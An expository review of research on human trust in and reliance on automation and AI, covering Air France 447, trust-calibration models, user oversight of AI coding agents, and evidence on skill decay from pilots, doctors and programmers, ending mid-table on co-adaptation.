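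### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings no longer matched, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the pilots never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

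The task of preventing a stall also passed to the pilots without an explicit request from anyone. The A330's flight computers normally prevent a stall however far back the pilot pulls the stick, but they dropped this protection when they lost reliable airspeed data. The other co-pilot read out the message announcing the change, but a pilot can perceive such a message without understanding what it means for the next movement of the stick. The stall warning made this harder because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid, and sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

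In its 2012 final report, the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, said the crew had lost almost all understanding of the situation. It also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so lack of awareness was not the only cause.

A trigger based on the crew's state could not have prevented the handover. The automation disengaged because its inputs had failed, and it would have had to respond to the failure whether the pilots were alert, bored or overloaded. Earlier spells of manual flying might have kept them more involved, but the stall protection would still have been working in normal flight, so they would not have experienced the aircraft as it was at the handover.

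An automatic system could have given the pilots more time only by using the instruments that still worked. The aircraft's pitch measurements remained valid, so a simpler autopilot mode could in principle have held a safe pitch and engine thrust while the pilots worked out what had failed. Designers would have had to build that mode, and the pilots would have had to know it was on.

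## Trust, self-confidence and calibrated reliance

Pilots who know which autopilot mode is on still have to judge how much of the flying they can leave to it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on this judgement, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost some of the benefit of having them. Parasuraman and Riley called the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse.

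### Trusting without relying, and relying without trusting

Lee and See describe several steps between trusting a machine, which is an attitude, and relying on it. A person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it. That trust combines with other attitudes, such as confidence in their own ability, to form an intention to use the machine or do the job by hand. Circumstances then determine whether they can act on that intention.

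An operator can therefore trust a machine without relying on it. In the coastal search, suppose eight pictures are waiting and the operator needs a minute to set up the software for the camera that took them. If looking through the pictures takes 40 seconds, even an operator who trusts the software completely will look through them without it.

People can also rely on a machine they distrust, sometimes because they are too busy to do the job themselves and sometimes because they doubt they could do it better. A driver in an unfamiliar city may follow a navigation system that has already sent them down two wrong roads, because they have no better idea of the way.

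Heavy use of an aid does not prove that people trust it. If nobody uses an aid, the only problem may be that it takes too long to switch on. In that case, persuading a search operator to trust it more would not save any time.

### Calibrating to a machine that changes

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. If the search software finds 90% of boats on calm water but only 50% in a heavy swell, an operator whose trust falls from 0.75 to 0.70 on a scale of 0 to 1 has noticed the difference but badly underestimated it.

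Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator who trusts the software to spot boats but not swimmers shows functional specificity. If their trust also falls when the swell rises and recovers when the swell drops, it has high temporal specificity.

When a machine never changes, every case an operator sees is evidence about the same success rate. An operator who watches fixed software search for 200 boats and find 90% of them can estimate its success rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If an adaptive system divides those boats equally among four arrangements, the operator sees only 50 boats under each, and the standard error for each rises to about 4 points. When an update changes the software itself, the earlier cases may no longer show how well it performs.

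An adaptive trigger can also make the evidence unrepresentative. Software that takes over only when the operator is busy will get many of its pictures from crowded harbours. The operator may form too low an opinion of it because those pictures are hard, or too high an opinion because they were too busy to notice what it missed.

Slow adjustment also makes reliance unstable, according to Lee and See, who compare it to a time delay in a control loop. An operator who reacts late may abandon the software after it has recovered, then return to it just as conditions get worse.

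O'Hara and Higgins, however, concluded that adaptive automation generally improved operators' understanding of the automation. People may well learn more about how a machine works when they keep exchanging tasks with it, but they still need enough experience with each division of tasks to know how well it performs.

### Experiments in a simulated milk plant

Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee used a simulation of a pasteurisation plant, which heats raw milk to make it safe, to study how trust in automation develops. Operators could run the pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The experimenters introduced faults, asked operators to rate their trust and recorded which controllers they used.

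In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. This can sustain trust that is no longer warranted, because people who rarely check the automation see few of its faults.

Trust depended on how predictable an error was as well as on its size. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one, presumably because operators can correct for a constant error, such as a pump that always runs 10% too fast.

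Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in a machine began with faith. Muir had expected it to develop as it does between people, from predictable behaviour to dependability and finally to faith. Lee and See attribute the result to a written description that told the operators what the automation was for before they had seen it work. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. The order in which trust develops therefore seems to depend on what people know at the start.

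In 1992 Lee and Moray found that operators' trust fell after a brief fault and then recovered over several trials. When a fault persisted, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so trust had some functional specificity.

Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series equation, in which trust on one trial depends partly on trust on the trial before. A simplified version is:

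T(t) = φ × T(t − 1) + a × P(t) − b × F(t) + e(t)

- T(t) is trust on trial *t*, and T(t − 1) is trust on the previous trial.
- P(t) is how well the plant performed.
- F(t) is the size of any fault.
- The weights *a* and *b* set how strongly performance and faults affect trust.
- φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier trust that carries over.
- e(t) is whatever the equation does not explain.

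The carry-over makes the effect of a fault fade gradually. If φ is 0.6, a fault lowers trust by 0.2 and performance then returns to normal, trust is still 0.12 lower after one trial, 0.07 lower after two and 0.04 lower after three. With φ at 0.9, it would still be about 0.15 lower after three trials.

This recovery depends on the operator continuing to see the machine work. Lee and See point out that people can watch software that highlights targets even when they are not relying on it, but cannot watch an automatic pump controller while they run the pump by hand. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in the milk plant did not recover fully when reliability improved.

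People tend to settle into either fully automatic or fully manual control, possibly because they see how well the controller works only when they use it. Someone with slightly more initial trust switches it on, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while someone with slightly less leaves it off and never gets that evidence.

### Trust against self-confidence

The operators' choices were related to their self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) also asked people how confident they were in their own manual control. They tended to choose automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. Lee and Moray published these results in 1994.

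A simple equation with the ingredients of Lee's model is:

A(t) = φ × A(t − 1) + c × [T(t) − S(t)] + B + e(t)

Here A(t) is how much the operator uses an automatic controller on trial *t*, S(t) is their self-confidence, *c* is the weight given to the difference between trust and self-confidence, and B is their bias towards or against automation. The carry-over φ now represents habit, and its value can differ from that in the trust equation.

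Lee's full model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. It also described their choices in a further experiment with different faults, where the personal biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. Trust and self-confidence don't account for all of this close fit. The model also includes each person's bias and previous behaviour, which could predict a good deal even if the difference between trust and self-confidence added little.

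An operator may start using a machine again even if their trust in it has not recovered. In the coastal search, an operator might begin the autumn with trust of 0.7 in the software and self-confidence of 0.6, so they let the software screen the pictures. If the software then misses a boat and their trust falls to 0.5, below their self-confidence, they go back to screening by hand.

The rescue service then puts the operator on radio duty for the winter. By spring, lack of practice has cut their self-confidence to 0.4. Their trust in the software is still 0.5, because they have seen nothing of it over the winter, so it is now higher than their self-confidence. The operator hands the pictures over to the software again, although they trust it less than they did in the autumn. A manager who looked only at usage would wrongly conclude that the operator's trust had recovered. Here the rota caused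 the lack of practice, but relying on the software can also cause it.

| | Trust | Self-confidence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7 | 0.6 | Software |
| After the missed boat | 0.5 | 0.6 | By hand |
| Spring | 0.5 | 0.4 | Software |

Whether these were good choices depends on how well the operator and the software could each find boats. If the software found 65% of boats throughout, while the operator found 60% in the autumn and 45% in the spring, the operator was wrong to abandon the software after a single miss and right to return to it.

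Self-confidence can also be miscalibrated. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that reproduced their own performance exactly. Correcting someone's trust in a machine will not produce good choices about when to rely on it if they overestimate their own ability.

A 1997 study by Kantowitz and colleagues of a car navigation aid fits Lee's account. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

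### Systems that estimate trust

Okamura and Yamada proposed in 2020 that a system should show people a cue when it detects that they trust it too much or too little. One way to detect this is to compare a person's choices with the choices that would give the best results. If the search software finds 50% of the boats in a heavy swell and the operator finds 65%, an operator who keeps giving the pictures to the software may trust it too much. A message about how badly the software performs in such conditions could prompt them to reconsider.

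This method needs good estimates of how well both the operator and the software perform in the current conditions. It also detects poor reliance rather than poor trust. The operator may know that the software struggles in a swell but still rely on it because an aircraft losing oil pressure needs attention.

Other systems treat trust as a hidden state that they infer from behaviour. Akash, Jain and colleagues did this in 2020 for a simulated reconnaissance mission in which an automated aid gave people advice. Their model divided trust and workload into a few levels and estimated both from whether people followed the advice, how fast they responded and how much information the aid gave them. A controller can use such a model, known as a partially observable Markov decision process, to choose the action with the best expected result. It might explain a recommendation more fully when it estimates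 that trust is too low, unless the person is too busy to read the explanation.

The system infers a person's trust by updating probabilities. Suppose a person with high trust follows 90% of the aid's recommendations and a person with low trust follows 50%, and the system starts by assigning each a probability of 50%. After one accepted recommendation, the probability of high trust rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. After a second, it rises to 76%. If the person then rejects a recommendation, it drops to 39%, assuming their trust has not changed. A busy person may follow advice because they have no time to check it, so a system that ignored workload could overestimate their trust.

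*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) reviews this research and reports that systems which respond to people's estimated state have measurably improved performance and safety in several settings. Jain helped to develop some of those systems. How well they work in new settings will depend on how accurate the estimates are, and Jeevanandam and Jain's own driving experiments show that accurate estimates are difficult to make.

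In the earlier experiment, *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) had 16 people travel in a simulated automated car that they could switch to manual control at any time. Construction zones made parts of the route harder. The simulation paused at certain junctions, and the drivers rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident.

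For each driver, the researchers fitted an equation in which trust depends on its previous value and the difficulty of the road, and similar equations for risk and workload. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if their trust is above a personal threshold, their perceived risk is below a second threshold, or their workload is above a third. Personal thresholds are useful because people interpret rating scales differently, so a trust rating of 0.6 may be enough for one driver to use the automation but not for another.

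When the researchers fitted the model to each complete drive, the typical error was at most 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, for all three ratings in nine of the 16 drivers. For 13 drivers, the model also predicted with more than 80% accuracy whether the automation was on. It was 100% accurate for two drivers, but only because they never switched between automatic and manual control and the model predicted that they wouldn't.

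Prediction was much harder. The researchers took the seven drivers whom the model had described well, fitted it again to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second. It predicted all the ratings within the error limit of 0.1 for only one driver. The typical error for trust ranged from 0.02 to 0.22, depending on the driver. The model predicted whether the automation was on with more than 80% accuracy for four drivers, but with only 41% and 36% accuracy for two others, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

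An error of 0.2 can easily reverse a predicted decision. In the search example, an operator with trust of 0.5 and self-confidence of 0.6 would tend to work manually, but if the system estimated trust at 0.7, it would predict that the operator would hand over the pictures.

In a 2026 study of 20 drivers, Jeevanandam and Jain estimated a range of possible values for each state instead of a single number. For most drivers, the estimates were at least 75% consistent with the test data. They also predicted reliance 15 to 60 seconds ahead better than two other methods did. A wider range is more likely to contain the right answer, so the consistency figure has to be read together with the width of the ranges.

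The simulated car made no mistakes in either experiment, although the drivers did not know this. The results therefore can't show whether the estimates would remain accurate after a fault, when calibration matters most. The car also did not respond to the estimates, so the experiments did not test whether doing so would help.

### When steering trust becomes manipulation

A company could use the same methods to make people rely on its product more than they should, because false information can affect people's trust just as true information can. Lee and See describe a 1995 study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. A designer might have wanted the faster responses, even though they came from misinforming people.

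Defenders of calibration usually argue that it aims to match trust to ability, so a calibrating system should lower trust as readily as it raises it. This can be checked. If a navigation company sends messages encouraging drivers to follow its directions even on roads where the directions are often wrong, it is promoting its product rather than calibrating trust.

A good aim does not justify every method. A system can mislead people with true information, for example by showing the search operator ten boats that the software found and none that it missed. Information meant to calibrate trust should therefore be representative as well as true. It should also still work when people know why they are seeing it, unlike the false gossip, which would have stopped working as soon as people learned its purpose. For example, the system can tell an operator that the software misses half the boats in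 a heavy swell, and that the message appeared because the operator seemed to be relying on the software too much.

A machine can sometimes adapt to people's trust without trying to change it. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest giving drivers who trust the car too much a longer warning before they have to take over, which could protect them even if their trust stayed the same.

These safeguards don't settle who chooses the target. A company that earns more when people use its product has a reason to overstate what the product can do, and users may have no way to check unless someone independent compares the company's messages with the product's real error rate. Even an honest company's system may "correct" people whose trust was already right if its estimates are inaccurate.

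### Approving the actions of AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents to run code and take other actions must decide how much the agents can do without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it act without asking.

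People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the period in which Claude works before returning to the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised instead that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the intervention rate almost doubled but rose by only four turns in every hundred.

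More automatic approval could mean that users have learned what the agent does well, that they are tired of approval requests, or that they have changed a setting they never liked. Many users who distrusted the product may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

The interruption rate is just as ambiguous, because it may rise even if people are no more watchful. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one before it starts, but someone who uses automatic approval has to stop it partway through. The rate could also rise if experienced users take on harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests they may. Many interruptions aren't meant to catch mistakes. Users stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%.

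The two trends together are more informative than either alone, since users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. But they still don't show good calibration, because two programmers can have the same approval and interruption rates and interrupt different turns. If both use automatic approval and the agent makes a serious mistake in nine of every hundred turns, one programmer could stop exactly those nine while the other stops nine turns that were going well and lets every mistake through.

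To measure calibration, researchers would need to know whether people intervened when the agent was wrong and left it alone when it was right. In Anthropic's data on its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people giving a more capable agent more freedom. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and average success rates don't show whether people intervened at the right moments.

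People's expertise in the task also affects how much they delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions. In a typical session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise.

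Experts may be better at judging what they can safely delegate, or they may just give clearer instructions. Claude also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert.

Checking a sample of the actions that nobody reviewed is the most direct way to find out what people miss. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) includes such checks in a proposed system for submarine crews who review an AI's analysis of security alerts. The system would estimate the crew's workload from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the crew was busy, the AI would handle more alerts itself and show the crew only the riskiest.

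Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach operators to approve whatever the AI recommends, so they propose recording every alert the AI handles alone and regularly requiring people to review a sample. They have not tested the design, but the reviews would show how often the AI was wrong on those alerts, which approval and interruption rates cannot show.

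## What happens to skills that are practised less

Reviewing a sample of an AI's decisions catches mistakes only if the reviewers can still judge such cases well. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people keep a skill by using it, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers can. Researchers have since tested pilots, students, doctors and programmers who had handed part of their work to a machine. The results seem to conflict, partly because "losing a skill" can mean several things.

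### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the coastal search software breaks down, and an operator working by hand finds fewer boats than operators did before the rescue service bought the software. The table lists four possible explanations and, for each, a study that could identify it.

| Change | In the coastal search | Study that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay, the loss of an acquired ability through lack of practice | An operator who searched by hand for years has got worse at it | Test experienced people without the machine before and after a long period of using it, alongside people who kept working by hand |
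| Failure to acquire the skill | An operator who has always had the software never learned to search by hand | Assign beginners at random to learn with or without the machine, then test both groups without it after a delay |
| Lower effort while help is expected | An operator who could still find the boats looks less carefully | Test people without the machine and give some of them a strong reason to try, which should restore their old performance at once |
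| Replacement by another skill | An operator has got worse at finding boats but better at catching the software's mistakes | Test both skills before and after |

Each change needs a different response. Practice can restore a decayed skill, but someone who never learned the skill needs teaching. Someone who has stopped trying does not need practice or teaching. If a more useful skill has replaced the old one, the service may not need to do anything.

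Medical researchers call the first two deskilling and never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these terms and a third, mis-skilling, which means learning the machine's errors as if they were correct.

Researchers have to test people without the machine, because good results with it may come mostly from the machine. But an unaided result can mislead when it is compared with an aided one. Suppose that in January an operator finds 60% of boats by hand and 80% with the software. In December the software fails and the operator finds 55%. Of the 25-point fall from 80% to 55%, 20 points come from losing the software, and only the other 5 could reflect lost skill. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that doing worse without a useful tool does not in itself show that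 using the tool did harm.

The operator has lost 5 points since the January baseline. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue that a baseline is not enough, because people who never use the tool also change over time. If a colleague who searched by hand all year improved from 60% to 63%, relying on the software has left the operator about 8 points below where manual practice would have. A later test shows whether the difference lasts. An operator who is back to normal after a week of manual work has a much smaller problem than one who is still behind after two months.

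### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

Some parts of a pilot's skill fade faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped their flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

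Airline pilots fly often, but computers now do much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, the pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which control movements to make, and then by hand without that display. Only two said they ever practised flying by hand without the display.

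The pilots flew by hand fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases in both hand-flown conditions, compared with 2% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In those few busy minutes, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and two of 32 in the other.

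Navigation was much worse. The pilots normally used a computer that stores the route and works out each next step, but in this test they had to navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers scored.

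Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that announces such faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but when one altimeter lagged, five did not check it against the others in the cockpit and strayed from their altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was false, a problem similar to the one the Air France 447 crew faced. Fifteen pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

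These results resemble the 1971 pattern, but they do not show that the pilots' skills had decayed. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, without an earlier baseline or a comparison group that had kept navigating by hand. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing strange instrument readings. Three of the 16 did not report much early training in it, and those who practised it at their airlines did no better than the rest.

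About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots tended to make more navigation errors if their thoughts strayed from the flight more often (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots whose minds wander may also have been weaker navigators to begin with.

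If the explanation is right, giving pilots back the controls may exercise the wrong skill. A pilot who flies a route by hand while the computer works out each next step is practising the skill that fades least with disuse.

A laboratory experiment with a baseline found almost the opposite pattern. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. After a day of training, all the students dealt with faults by hand for 40 minutes, which provided the baseline. For the next two hours, three groups had an automated aid while a fourth continued by hand. The first group's aid diagnosed the faults, the second group's also recommended what to do, and the third group's also carried out the recommendation once the student agreed. Everyone then worked by hand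 for a final 40 minutes.

When they returned to manual work, the three aided groups diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Students whose aid had only diagnosed or advised were also better than before at keeping the oxygen level within its limits, while those whose aid had acted for them were slightly worse. This difference was statistically significant, but Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak.

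The students had learned the task only the day before and most were still improving, so the third group mainly missed out on practice rather than losing an established skill. Two hours with an aid also can't show what would happen over several months. But the experiment helps explain why thinking suffered in one study and control in the other. While the aid was working correctly, the students still checked more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, so they kept practising diagnosis. The third group had no such practice in controlling the oxygen. People may lose skill in whichever parts of a job they stop doing, including the mental parts.

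### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most widely reported evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspected adenomas on the screen. It compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those they did without it in the three months after.

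According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall was still linked with AI after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Because the doctors worked without AI in both periods, the fall in their detection rate can't be due to the missing software. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could have contributed. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the doctors had the software only on some days. If the centres booked different kinds of patients on the days without it, the detection rate could have changed without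 any change in the doctors.

Even if AI did cause the fall, skill decay is not the most obvious explanation. Each doctor had already done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and they did another 34 on average without AI during the second period, so a well-practised skill would have had to fade remarkably fast. Skill loss is more plausible over a much longer period, as with accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks after more than ten years with an automated system. The study is usually cited as evidence of deskilling, but Budzyń and colleagues describe lower effort when they say that continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it.

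A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

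| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly. However, the odds ratio for their detection after AI compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in Poland. The trial therefore weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not rule it out. It was not randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

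Both results could be right if the Polish doctors were making less effort but had kept their skill. They had AI on some days and not others, so they may have got used to having help. The Norwegian doctors had no AI in the last phase and may have gone back to searching as carefully as before. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also measured different outcomes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

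### Learning a task with help

The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed little sign of having learned from AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were almost the same as before it (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The group's unadjusted detection rate rose while they had AI and was still higher afterwards, at 36.3% compared with 31.9% at the start. But three doctors with low detection rates did 299 of the 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of the 476 in the last, which raised the group's average.

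Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but they conclude that AI produced neither upskilling nor deskilling. For people who are still learning, however, staying at the same level can be a loss. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors without AI, who might have improved over the roughly 17 months that passed, on average, between the first and last phases.

Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by assigning people at random. As Lenharo describes their trial, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with access to web search and instructions. Half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code.

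This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies, but it concerns learning rather than decay. Lenharo's article presents the trial as evidence that AI degrades engineers' abilities, although the engineers in the AI group could have learned less than the others without losing anything they already knew. The quiz covered a single task, so it can't show whether the gap would grow or close over months of work. The weakness in finding errors is still worrying, because programmers who use AI agents have to find errors in code they did not write.

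Help from a machine can also build skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues in which people who had practised writing with AI later wrote better without it. This is the right kind of test because it measures what people can do on their own.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found signs of learning among 5,172 customer support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer conversations. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of this gain when outages forced them to work without it. Less experienced agents also seemed to adopt stronger agents' ways of communicating.

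An outage is a useful test because agents have to keep working without the machine's help. If they had only been copying the suggested replies, their productivity should have dropped back to its old level during an outage. But the company did not create outages at random, and an agent who copes well during an outage might not keep the skill through several months without help. The evidence also comes from one kind of work at one company.

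Tsipursky attributes the different results to how people use the help. An agent edits a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and soon has another customer to try it on. Someone who copies a complete solution may skip the thinking the exercise was meant to prompt. This explanation is plausible. It fits a school mathematics trial in which students who could get answers from a chatbot did worse in a later exam, while students with a guided tutor did not. It also fits Manzey's students, who kept their ability to diagnose faults while checking a machine's diagnoses. However, these studies differ in many other ways, including the task, the participants and the time before the test, so comparing them can't confirm the explanation.

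People can learn a machine's mistakes in the same way. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. The trainees repeated the bias in later decisions without the AI, but were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases it had judged correctly. An average score across all cases could have hidden both effects. In the coastal search, an operator trained by software that overlooks grey boats might become better at finding boats in general but worse at finding grey ones.

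### Whether people notice their own decline

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI users may lose skill without realising it. A surgeon who stops operating for a year knows they are out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant sees successful operations and may not ask how much of the success is their own. Similarly, learners may think they understand a task because an assistant makes it feel easy.

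Macnamara and colleagues also expect AI to cause more decay than older automation did, because thinking skills fade faster than physical ones and AI assistants take over more of the thinking. But people can use an assistant and still practise. A radiologist gets that practice by studying an image before looking at the AI's marks, but not by looking only at the marks. Macnamara and colleagues also describe the errors of Casner's pilots as major declines, but a single test without a baseline cannot show that.

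Their article is a theoretical argument with no new measurements. When they wrote it, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help improved people's logical reasoning but left them poor at judging how well they had done. This shows that people can misjudge their performance while using AI, but not that their own ability had declined or that they had failed to notice a decline.

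People also misjudge themselves without AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues of 157 first-year medical students who practised on simulated patients. Between 95% and 98% of them overestimated how well they had done. Overconfidence among AI users is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it, because they might have been just as overconfident before they started using it.

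Some evidence suggests that professionals are aware of the danger. In a 2026 survey of US health workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But people can worry about losing skills without knowing how much skill they have already lost.

Researchers could test the claim directly by asking people to predict their score without AI and then measuring it, both before and after a period of using AI. Suppose search operators predict in January that they will find 60% of the boats without AI, and they do. A year later they predict 58% and find 50%. They have noticed only 2 of the 10 points they lost. A comparison group working without AI would show whether this gap comes from using it.

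Lee found that how people divide work with a machine depends partly on their self-confidence. If their confidence stays high while their skill falls, they may take over when the machine would do better.

### Adaptive automation over several months

An early hope for adaptive automation was that it would keep people in practice. O'Hara and Higgins do not include retained skill among the benefits they report in their summary of the research.

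The experiments usually cited in favour of adaptive automation did not test whether it preserves skill over months better than static automation does. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, for example, found that monitoring improved after ten minutes of manual work, but this does not show that people could still do the work by hand six months later.

Adaptive automation also may not preserve the most important skills. A system triggered by workload takes tasks away when the work is hard and returns them when it is easy. Suppose the coastal search has 40 difficult sightings in a year, and 30 of them happen in busy periods when the software is screening the pictures. The operator gets to practise on only ten, along with many hours of empty sea. If the software later fails over a crowded harbour, the operator will face the kind of search that the system has been taking away. Static automation that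 screened every picture would leave them with even less practice, but an adaptive system might still preserve only the easy part of the skill.

To find out, a rescue service could randomly assign operators to static automation, adaptive automation, or a fixed schedule with as many manual hours as the adaptive group. It would test everyone without the software at the start and after six months, on both easy and difficult searches. If operators on the fixed schedule kept as much skill as those with the adaptive system, the service could protect skills with a rota, without measuring workload.

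## When the person and the machine both learn

That trial would compare three systems, each with a rule that stays fixed for all six months. If the software also learned from the operators, they and the software would be adapting to each other throughout the trial.

A person and a machine co-adapt only if both come to act differently than before in the same situation, and each one's change is partly a response to the other's behaviour.

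| Arrangement | Does the machine learn? | Does the person learn? | Example from the coastal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Yes | No | The software learns that this operator likes to see small objects first, and the operator works as before |
| Training | No | Yes | The operator learns which pictures a fixed program gets wrong |
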